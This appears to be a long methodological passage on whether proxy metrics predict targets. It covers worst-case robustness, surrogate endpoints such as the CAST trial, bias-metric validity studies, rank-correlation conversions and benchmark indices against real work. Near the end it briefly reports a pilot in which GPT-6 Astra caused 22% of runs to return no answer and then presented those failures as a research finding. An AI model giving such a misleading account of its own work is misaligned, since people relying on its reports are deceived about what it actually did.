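Good tuning still doesn't make long extrapolations safe. When p and d are very large, the last two terms of the formula vanish and the forecast depends almost entirely on ε, which results from small models barely determine. Separate samples of 128 runs per size gave very different values of ε. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two places for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. They fitted the formula at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked it at 134 million. Placing the layers before each processing step was better at all the sizes they tried. Beyond those sizes, the forecast depended on what they assumed about ε. If both designs have the same ε, placing the layers before each step remains better, but if each has its own, the other design eventually overtakes it.

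They therefore recommend loss for comparing model designs on a fixed corpus, and they check on a few tasks that accuracy still follows loss. They don't recommend loss for choosing the corpus, which is the decision Magnusson and colleagues designed their 25 corpora to test.

### Average or worst case

A team with scores from several held-out conditions has to decide how to combine them. Suppose proxy A puts 5% of model pairs in the wrong order in 19 conditions and 100% in the twentieth, while proxy B gets 20% wrong in every condition. A looks better on average, with an error of about 10% compared with 20% for B, but a team that trusts A in the twentieth condition will choose the worse model every time.

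Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue for judging a measure by its worst condition. They define the robust error of a predictor φ as

robust error(φ) = max over e in F of E[ℓ(φ, ω)], with ω drawn from condition e

F is the set of conditions, ω is the record of one experiment, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The expectation E averages over the experiments within one condition, and the maximum then picks the condition with the highest average penalty. (The original formula has a supremum, which is the same as a maximum when the number of conditions is finite.)

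They applied this to image classifiers and to 24 of the complexity measures that Jiang and colleagues had studied. Each condition was a pair of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two layers against three. They trained ten networks with different random starts for each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks per condition. The penalty was the sign-error,

SE = ½ E[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)]

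where G and G′ are the generalization gaps of the two networks and C and C′ are their scores on the measure. If the measure and the gap agree on the order, the product of the signs is 1 and the pair adds nothing. If they disagree, the product is −1 and the pair counts as one error. Without ties, the sign-error is therefore one minus the pair accuracy, so 0 is perfect, 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is always wrong.

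Across 1.6 million pairs, each of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 1 in at least one condition. Some still did well on average, so a summary like Jiang and colleagues' averaged Kendall coefficient would have made them look successful. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training images, but many failed in most of the conditions that changed network depth. One of the better measures failed on depth almost only with CIFAR-10, one of the two image datasets, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

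The case for judging a proxy by its worst condition rather than its average is strongest when a team will use it in one particular setting. If the team is about to change the depth of its networks, how well the proxy handles changes in training set size is irrelevant. An average also depends on how many conditions of each kind the researchers included, and they can raise it by adding easy ones.

But the worst of many conditions tends to look worse than it is, for the same reason that the best of many proxies tends to look better than it is. Suppose a proxy correctly orders 80% of pairs in each of 50 conditions, and researchers test ten independent pairs in each. There is about an 81% chance that at least one condition will show five or fewer correct pairs, no better than a coin flip. Dziugaite and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding conditions in which the difference between the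 networks was within the noise, which left only 328 of about 4,000 conditions that changed the network's width. The worst-case error can also only stay the same or rise as researchers add conditions, so a wide enough search can make even a proxy that works wherever the team needs it look useless.

A proxy's average score across the tested conditions is enough when a team will make many decisions, each mistake does little harm, and those conditions resemble the ones the team will meet. Before a single expensive training run, the team needs the proxy's score in the condition closest to that run, and a low score there should outweigh a high average across the others.

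Sometimes the two criteria agree. In their forecasting experiment, Patel and colleagues predicted the final accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on ten benchmarks from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. They chose a proxy for each benchmark by fitting it on one half of those early steps and testing it on the other, and compared the proxies' forecasts with forecasts from loss and from the amount of computation.

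| Forecast from | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Benchmarks with the smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 2.4 | 6.9 | 5 |
| Loss | 5.9 | 13.1 | 3 |
| Computation | 5.5 | 12.9 | 2 |

The proxy had the lowest average error and the lowest maximum error. But it gave the best forecast on only half of the benchmarks, and on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from computation was almost exact. Each error comes from one final checkpoint of one model, so the 6.9-point miss could reflect a real weakness of the proxy on that benchmark or chance variation in that training run. A second training run with a different random start would help tell which.

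## Testing whether changing the proxy changes the target: bias in word vectors and applications

A proxy can rank new models, tasks and languages correctly and still mislead a team that tries to raise the proxy score. Vectors trained on more text may score higher on a word similarity test and also make word labelling more accurate. But a team that raises the similarity score by adjusting finished vectors with a thesaurus hasn't added any text, so labelling accuracy may not improve.

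Research on social bias relies heavily on the assumption that improving a proxy improves the target. Word vectors pick up stereotypes from text, and researchers have developed many methods to remove these stereotypes, hoping that applications will then treat people more fairly. About a third of the papers on bias in NLP concerned word vectors, but Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier research confirming this effect.

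### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Cholesterol, for example, can stand in for death from heart disease. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. It must predict the outcome, and it must account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. In plain words, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the forecast:

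P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

If patients on a drug die more often than untreated patients with the same cholesterol level, the drug has an effect that cholesterol levels don't reflect.

The best-known failure concerns premature ventricular complexes, which are early, irregular heartbeats. Doctors thought these beats might precede lethal rhythm disturbances and treated them in hospital patients for two decades without empirical evidence, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths.

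*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial of 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six irregular heartbeats an hour. Of these, 755 received one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die of a rhythm disturbance. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the irregular beats. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, with more deaths in the treated group.

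Irregular beats may well identify patients at higher risk. But the drugs also provoked lethal rhythms, and the number of irregular beats did not reflect that harm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the CAST result to kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered.

One trial can refute a surrogate, but supporting one takes many. The usual method is to collect randomised trials that measured both endpoints and check whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. Researchers can test a proxy in the same way, by treating each change to a model as a trial. If Δx is the resulting change in the proxy and Δy the change in the target, they fit

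Δy = bₘ · Δx + cₘ

separately for each method m of changing the model. Here b is how much the target moves per unit of proxy, and c is any effect on the target that the proxy misses. A proxy that meets Prentice's condition has the same b for every method and a c of zero.

### WEAT and the performance gap

The most common proxy for bias in word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It was designed to show that word vectors reproduce associations that psychologists had measured in people, and researchers later adopted it as a predictor of bias. It uses two lists of concepts, X and Y, such as stereotypically male and female jobs, and two lists of attributes, A and B, such as male and female words. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, give the standard formula. The association of a word w is

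s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

(The paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues prints the formula with the largest cosine in place of each average.) Here is an invented example, with "engineer" and "carpenter" in X and "nurse" and "secretary" in Y:

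| Word | he | man | she | woman | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| carpenter | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| secretary | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The average of s is 0.25 for X and −0.20 for Y, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.275, so d = 0.45 / 0.275 = 1.63. Vectors with no such stereotype would have a d near zero.

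Because the effect size d is computed by dividing by the standard deviation, it can stay the same even when the associations weaken. If a debiasing method halved all four associations, the standard deviation would halve too, and d would still be 1.63. d measures how cleanly the two lists separate, while an application may respond to how strong the associations are.

The target is a performance gap, the difference in an application's performance between two groups. A hate speech detector's recall is the share of hateful posts it catches, and its precision is the share of the posts it flags that are hateful. If it catches 74% of the abuse aimed at men and 80% of the abuse aimed at women, the recall gap (men minus women) is −6 percentage points. Low recall does harm by letting abuse through, and low precision does harm by censoring harmless posts.

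WinoBias is the standard test of bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. It pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" with the same sentence using "she". The gap is the system's performance on sentences that fit the stereotype minus its performance on sentences that go against it.

### Making vectors less biased and more biased

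Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested WEAT on hundreds of trained models. Each experiment had the same steps:

1. Train word vectors on suitable text, which was Wikipedia for coreference and tweets for hate speech.
2. Make the vectors less biased or, by running the same method in reverse, more biased.
3. Measure WEAT on the new vectors.
4. Train the application on the vectors, which stay frozen, and measure its performance gap.
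5. Repeat with more modifications, and compute Pearson's r between WEAT and the gap.

Increasing the bias on purpose, which they call overbiasing, was new. It gives a wider range of scores than debiasing alone could.

The experiments used two methods to modify the vectors. Dataset balancing changes the text before training. To debias, it removes some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and to overbias, it removes some that go against the stereotype, such as "She was a talented analyst". The experiments limited these removals to less than 5% of the text. Attract-Repel changes the finished vectors. To debias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", and to overbias, it does the opposite. A company with its own data could use balancing, but a small team that downloads public vectors could only use a method like Attract-Repel.

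Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used skip-gram word2vec and fastText in English and Spanish. For English they ran three WEAT tests, which compare career with family words, mathematics with arts words, and science with arts words. The existing Spanish lists were direct translations, and nearly all the nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* and *novela*. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test would have measured grammatical gender as well as stereotype. They wrote new lists balanced for grammatical gender and added a name-based test for bias against migrants.

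With precision and recall gaps for each combination, this made 32 experiments.

| Application and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive | no significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | none | moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | negative for precision in some subsets | positive for recall after balancing only |

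No relation between word-vector bias and application bias held across all the conditions of any application. The clearest correlation was for coreference with word2vec, which the researchers expected because WinoBias and WEAT both concern careers. They suggest that fastText is less predictable because it uses vectors for pieces of words. "Childish" shares pieces with "child", so changing one word's vector affects many others.

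In English hate speech detection, the relationship between WEAT and the recall gap depends on the method used to change WEAT. The correlation is moderately positive after Attract-Repel and moderately negative after dataset balancing. Both trends appear with both kinds of vectors and are stronger with fastText. When results from the two methods are plotted together, the opposite trends cancel and the measures appear unrelated, as in Simpson's paradox.

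A team that knew only that its WEAT score had fallen could not tell which way the recall gap had moved without also knowing which method had lowered the score, so WEAT fails Prentice's condition here. With unmodified vectors, the detectors' recall was already 6 points lower for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measure the gap as male minus female, so the positive trend for Attract-Repel means that lowering WEAT with that method would tend to make the gap more negative and the detector less even-handed. The effect is small, because recall varied much less than precision in these experiments.

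They conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. Their evidence for this is strong, because they changed the vectors instead of comparing existing ones and found that the change in WEAT did not reliably predict the change in the application's bias. Their results are weaker evidence that no test on word vectors could work. Each experiment had at most about 20 sets of vectors, and the Spanish scores were close together, which lowers any correlation. The word lists may also have been wrong for the applications.

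### The reply: matching the word lists

Katô and Miyao pursued the objection about word lists. The career words in WEAT's career and family test include "salary", "office" and "corporation", while the sentences in WinoBias mention physicians and secretaries. If the two tests measure different stereotypes, a low correlation between them is weak evidence about whether tests on vectors can predict bias in applications.

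They therefore took the word lists from the application tests. For coreference, these were the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, with "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they found the words most typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of the two groups being compared, then edited the lists by hand. They added a test for racial bias, comparing tweets that sound white with tweets that sound African-American. By varying the strength of both modification methods, they made 45 sets of vectors for each comparison.

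The table gives Spearman's rho between WEAT and the gap in F-score, which combines precision and recall. The two coreference rows differ in whether the grammar of the sentence helps identify the right person.

| Target | word2vec, matched lists | word2vec, standard lists | fastText, matched lists | fastText, standard lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, grammar doesn't help | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
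| Coreference, grammar helps | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, gender | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

Matching the lists raised the correlation for coreference from around zero to between 0.83 and 0.91, but made little difference for hate speech. Another test on the vectors, which trains a small classifier on the attribute words, had a correlation of only 0.56 to 0.67 with coreference.

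The matched and standard columns differ in the vectors as well as the measurement, because Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to modify the vectors. They changed the associations of job words for the matched columns, and the associations of words for careers, families, science and art for the standard columns. The second change may have had little effect on how a coreference system treats physicians and secretaries. If so, the coreference gap varied mostly by chance, and no word list would have predicted it. The results support the narrower claim that changing the associations of particular jobs changes both the WEAT score for those jobs and the coreference gap on sentences about them.

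Katô and Miyao suggest that the two applications differ because WinoBias depends directly on which job a system links to which pronoun, while a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The choice of F-score also matters. If the vectors link one group more closely with hateful words, the detector flags more of that group's tweets, which raises recall and lowers precision for that group but barely changes the F-score. The gaps in precision and recall should therefore correlate with WEAT in opposite directions. With the matched lists, all eight correlations (two gaps, two kinds of bias, two algorithms) have the predicted sign, but they are weak, between 0.09 and 0.33 in size, and only the strongest is significant. They are also not independent, because precision and recall tend to move against each other. Still, the matched WEAT may contain a little information about hate speech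 detection that the F-score hides.

Even for coreference, where the two measures correlate strongly, Katô and Miyao advise against replacing WinoBias with WEAT. Vectors with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F-score, so a team that debiased its vectors until they reached that score would be wrong to declare the system fair. Katô and Miyao's tables also pool the two modification methods, so they don't show whether the relation is the same for each.

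### Comparing existing language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, asked the same question about 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Their proxies for toxicity and sentiment were CEAT, which adapts WEAT to vectors that change with context, and ILPS, which measures how much naming a group raises the probability of a word such as "happy". The targets were false alarms in toxicity and hate speech detection, and the toxicity and sentiment of generated text. They scored each model by how much its results varied between groups, and lower variance counted as fairer.

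Of the 24 correlations for gender, race and religion, 11 were positive and 13 negative, ranging from −0.58 to 0.73. A third proxy, StereoSet, tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite. None of its five correlations with stereotypes in generated text was significant.

Matching the proxy to the target helped here as well. When Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, eight of its nine correlations with toxicity rose and one stayed the same. The correlation with toxic text about gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Using the same racial groups in StereoSet and the stereotype test, however, raised the correlation only from −0.18 to 0.08. The generation results come from 12 models, because seven of the 19 could not generate text properly. The target scores were also unstable, as raising a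 setting that controls randomness in GPT-2's output increased the share of sentences classified as negative from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Nobody had debiased any of these models, so the study does not test what happens when somebody improves the proxy. The models also differ in size, design and training text, which are possible confounders.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, used targets closer to real use. They asked seven models to write bedtime stories, user personas (short descriptions of imagined customers) and English exercises about people in 40 occupations, and counted male and female characters. They compared the results with those of three short artificial tests, which they call "trick tests". Of the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three trick tests, but it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons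 with realistic tasks. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average.

Three models are too few to show that the tests are useless. Results on the realistic tasks also disagreed with one another, which is more informative. If two targets are uncorrelated, no proxy can correlate above 0.71 with both, and with three uncorrelated targets the limit is 0.58 (1/√3). If bias is uncorrelated across stories, personas and exercises, no general bias score could predict all three well.

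### Strong correlations within a model

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Bias after Prompting*. They argued that earlier studies had used different metrics for the proxy and the target, so they used one metric for both. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They computed this both from the model's raw word probabilities and from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in each of four models.

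These correlations compare occupations within each model, so they mean that if a model links carpenters with men in its raw predictions, it also does so when answering a prompt. They don't establish that a model with less raw bias is less biased when prompted, but the paper's tables allow a rough check. The scores below are the average size of the bias over the 40 occupations, in percentage points, using prompts with three worked examples. (The scores without examples are identical for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, probably because of a copying error.) Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

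| Model | Raw bias | Bias when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 22.0 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B, tuned | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Falcon 40B, untuned | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 36.9 | 25.7 |
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 40.9 | 23.5 |

Across these six models, Spearman's rho is 0.03. Six points are too few for a firm estimate, but the contrast with 0.94 shows how much the correlation depends on what each point represents. The table also compares two models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered Mistral's raw bias by 6.8 points and raised its prompted bias by 5.7. For Falcon the changes were −1.5 and +0.9, which may be noise. Part of the rise in Mistral's prompted bias could come from better answers, because a model that often guesses will show less consistent bias, and Mistral was right on only 74% of unambiguous sentences before tuning,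 against 93% after.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried to reduce bias through the prompt, which changes the target but leaves the raw bias unchanged. Most of the methods did little. One, which first replaces gendered terms with neutral placeholders, cut the prompted bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8 to 5.7 points. The raw score could not have predicted this improvement because it stayed the same. The same method worked poorly on Mistral and Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should build fairer models before anyone prompts them. That is reasonable, but testing it would require reducing the raw bias and measuring the prompted bias again.

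### Evidence from 2026

Several studies from 2026 separate what a model associates with a group from how it treats that group. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight current models on Chilean surnames that signal social class. The proxy was how many of 100 probability points a model assigned to high-status outcomes, such as a prestigious university, given only a surname. Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more points than common ones. The target was the difference in a model's scores for applicants to universities, jobs, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname.

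Five of the eight models treated elite and common surnames the same to within a tenth of a standard deviation, a margin chosen in advance. The other three results were imprecise or borderline. Across the eight models, the proxy and the target correlated at 0.20, with a 95% interval of about −0.59 to 0.79. Nearly every model had a decision effect close to zero, so the target hardly varied and no proxy could have correlated strongly with it. The study is good evidence that a strong association need not lead to biased decisions in current models, but it can't show whether association would predict bias in models that do discriminate.

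Even within one model, a prompt's bias score in one use may not predict its score in another. *MIRAGE* (2026) measured anti-Muslim bias in six models. Bias in text completions correlated with bias in step-by-step reasoning (ρ = 0.61), but less with bias when the model acted as an agent (ρ = 0.34). About 38% of the prompts with a large bias in the agent setting had shown little violent content in plain completions. In a study of Nepali stereotypes, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's stated agreement with a stereotype had a weak and often negative relation to bias in its completions. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested simple classifiers that detect bias from a model's internal vectors. They separated artificial sentence pairs perfectly, but on realistic text they ranked a biased example above an unbiased one only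 55% to 75% of the time, where 50% is guessing. Results on artificial sentences may therefore overstate how well a bias test works in ordinary use.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten leading models. Eight of the tests found gender bias, but they ranked the models differently. Agreement between the rankings was no better than chance, with a Kendall's W of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). When they added six weaker models, several tests became more reliable but agreement between tests did not improve, which they take as a sign that the tests measure different things.

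The direction of the bias depended on the format. Models that wrote personas or resolved pronouns followed stereotypes, while models forced to choose between equal job candidates favoured women. Mistral Large had the strongest stereotypes in coreference (0.83, where 0 is no bias) but no average bias in hiring (0.00), while Qwen3-235B scored 0.18 in coreference and −0.83 in hiring. Spearman's rho between the two tests is about 0.54, calculated from the printed scores of the nine models that took both. Models with stronger male stereotypes in coreference tended to favour women less in hiring, but choosing the least biased model on one test would often mean choosing a strongly biased model on the other.

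Changes to training data cause similar disagreements between proxies. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared models trained on the 25 text collections that Magnusson and colleagues had used. Removing Reddit posts from one collection moved the gender scores closer to neutral on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but moved the race scores on the two benchmarks in opposite directions. A developer would conclude that the change reduced racial bias or increased it, depending on the benchmark. Random variation may explain some of these differences. Across ten models that differed only in their random start, the overall scores had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 points, but the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance spanned 19 points.

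A more favourable result concerns a different kind of proxy, a small model in place of a larger one. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) applied the same debiasing methods to BERT and to two small models trained on little text, and compared the changes in bias and performance. The changes in BERT had a canonical correlation of 0.98 with those in one small model and 0.80 with those in the other. Canonical correlation uses the weights that make the correlation as high as possible, so these figures will be too high if there are few methods to compare. But this is the right kind of evidence, because it compares changes to models rather than the models themselves. It supports using small models to screen debiasing methods, though it doesn't show that bias scores from small or large models predict harm in an application.

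### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. A proxy usually reflects other things besides the target, and optimisation favours whichever part is easiest to change. For this reason, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out a popular family of debiasing methods that remove a "gender direction" from the vectors. Earlier research had found that these methods leave each word's nearest neighbours unchanged, so the team expected them to lower WEAT without making any application fairer.

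Something similar may have happened to BBQ, a widely used test that asks a model about a person when the text doesn't give the answer, so the right response is that the answer is unknown. Guey and colleagues found that leading models now respond this way nearly every time, and they think developers have trained away most of the bias that direct tests like this one measure. Differences between models accounted for 0.5% of the variation in BBQ scores among the ten leading models and 10.8% once the six weaker models were included. Yet the leading models still wrote strongly stereotypical personas. BBQ may once have separated more biased models from less biased ones, but it can no longer do so among these ten.

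*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found a pattern that also fits Goodhart's law. Stereotypes about race appeared in 36% of models' sentence completions and stereotypes about religion in 42%. These are the two kinds of bias with the most benchmarks. The figures were 55% for caste and 69% for social class, which have only one or two benchmarks each. Benchmarks may have led developers to work on race and religion, but the rates could also differ for other reasons, such as how openly people write about each kind of bias.

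Optimising one score can also make others worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models, measured bias related to gender, profession, religion and race, and found that reducing one kind could increase another. Measuring only the targeted kind would have missed these increases.

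## Deciding what a proxy may be used for

A team can estimate how often a proxy scores the worse of two models higher, and how good the proxy's top-scoring model is likely to be. These estimates help the team decide whether the proxy can replace the full test, shorten the list of candidates, or only make the full test cheaper. A correlation of 0.81 doesn't directly give either estimate, even if it has passed all the earlier checks.

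### How often the proxy picks the better model

With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties, Kendall's tau converts exactly:

pair accuracy = C / (C + D) = (1 + τ) / 2

The tau of 0.60 for the five invented models corresponds to a pair accuracy of 80%, meaning that eight of the ten pairs were ordered correctly. Random guessing gets 50%, so a pair accuracy of 60% is a weak result.

Spearman's rho has no exact conversion, because it depends on how far each model is out of place as well as on which pairs are out of order. An approximate one assumes that the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each score has a bell curve and a straight line relates them. Then, with angles in radians,

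r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

pair accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

For ρ = 0.81, r is 0.823, its arcsine is 0.967, and the pair accuracy is 0.5 + 0.308, or about 81%. The table's last column applies this conversion to a choice among 25 models, which form 300 pairs.

| Spearman's rho | Pair accuracy | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 62% | 113 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 98 |
| 0.60 | 71% | 86 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 74 |
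| 0.81 | 81% | 58 |
| 0.90 | 86% | 41 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 29 |

The top and middle rows include the average held-out rho that Patel and colleagues reported for loss on web text (0.36) and for their learned ranking (0.81). Among the 153 pairs that 18 models form, loss would misorder about 58 and the learned ranking about 29. The learned ranking's rho was 0.73 on each of the two competition mathematics tests, or about 77% of pairs ordered correctly, and 0.88 on two broad academic tests, or about 85%.

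The conversion is rough for small populations. For the five invented models, a rho of 0.80 converts to 80%, which matches the true share. For the nine window sizes of Chiu and colleagues, the rho of −0.90 between WordSim-353 and chunking converts to 14%, but the true share was three pairs in 36, or 8%. It is better to count the pairs when the scores are available and use the formula only for published coefficients.

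### Close pairs are harder

Pair accuracy averages over easy and hard pairs. Under the same normal model, a team can calculate how it changes with the distance between two models. Put both measures in units of their standard deviations, and suppose that two models differ by δ on the proxy. Their difference on the target then averages rδ and has a standard deviation of √[2(1 − r²)], so the chance that the proxy has picked the better model is

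Φ( rδ / √[2(1 − r²)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard normal value falls below the number in brackets.

| Gap on the proxy (standard deviations) | r = 0.80 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 86% |
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 2 | 97% | 100% |
| All pairs | 80% | 90% |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.80 is nearly certain to rank two models correctly if they are two standard deviations apart, but it does little better than chance if they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Even at a correlation of 0.95, the ranking of very close pairs remains doubtful.

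Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) measured this effect on real systems in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. In the recent papers on summarizing news articles that they surveyed, the average reported improvement was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, on a scale of 0 to 100. But researchers usually validate ROUGE on systems that differ by 5 or 10 points, so Deutsch and colleagues recomputed Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores. They used the SummEval and REALSumm collections from their earlier study, which contain 16 and 25 systems.

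| Metric and collection | τ, all pairs | τ, close pairs | Pair accuracy, all to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 | 89% to 71% |
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 | 73% to 54% |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 | 87% to 50% |

"Close" means less than 0.5 points apart for ROUGE-1, and the closest 20% of pairs for BERTScore, which matches the words of two summaries by comparing their vectors. In these data, a typical published gain in ROUGE-1 gives almost no information about which system people would prefer.

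These figures are imprecise because they come from only 24 pairs, a fifth of the 120 that sixteen systems make. A tau of 0.08 corresponds to 13 pairs ordered correctly and 11 incorrectly, and BERTScore's 0.42 corresponds to 17 and 7. If ROUGE-1 ordered 70% of such pairs correctly in general, it would get 13 or fewer of 24 right about 7% of the time. Some of the metrics' apparent failure also comes from noise in the human ratings. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked the systems by human rating on two random sets of articles, the two rankings agreed at a tau of 0.80 to 0.85 at best. The human rankings therefore disagreed on 8 to 10% of all pairs, and presumably on a larger share of the close ones.

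Deutsch and colleagues recommend that future studies spend their human ratings on direct comparisons between similar systems. They also point out an easily fixed mistake. Researchers compare systems by their ROUGE scores on the full test set of 11,490 articles, but validate ROUGE with scores computed on only the 100 articles that people rated. Computing ROUGE on the full set cut the variance of its scores by about 99%. It also narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm, although these intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of systems. Since a proxy takes little effort to compute, a team should run it on every available input and validate the same version that it will use.

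Despite these results, ROUGE can still be useful over the long run. Ten real gains of half a point add up to five points, and ROUGE usually ranks systems correctly when they differ by that much. Deutsch and colleagues compare this gradual progress to training a neural network in small noisy steps, where single steps can go wrong but the average direction is good. The argument holds only if nobody is optimising ROUGE itself.

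### Index scores and real work

Two leading language models of 2026 are one such close pair. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it sets for employees.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), both models averaged 65% on the work tasks, so the two-point lead on the index did not correspond to better performance there. The models' order also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. In Lee's breakdown, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

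This comparison covers one pair of models and one organisation's tasks. The October round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If two models typically differ by 25 points on a single task, their average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so equal averages could hide a real difference in either direction. The comparison also covers only the top of the range, and the index may still separate these models from much weaker ones, which is easier.

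Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark results can differ from performance on actual work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on those benchmarks. The graded work included less clear-cut judgments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

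On their scale, a score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the output for every one of those tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the index. Choosing the better assistant requires only that the models be ranked correctly, but handing over the task requires a score near 100%, and no correlation can show that a model has reached it.

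### What to expect of the proxy's winner

Suppose that the team from the opening example picks the model with the highest proxy score out of 25. Among 25 random draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. The best prediction of the winner's position on the target is r times its position on the proxy:

expected lead on target = r × lead on proxy = 0.8 × 1.97 = 1.57

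This shrinkage is regression to the mean. A model ranks first on the proxy partly because it is good and partly because the proxy overrates it, and only the first part carries over to the target. If the 25 models average 60% accuracy on the target with a standard deviation of 5 points, a team that expects the whole lead to carry over will forecast 70%, when it should forecast 68%. The model's actual accuracy will also vary around the forecast, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

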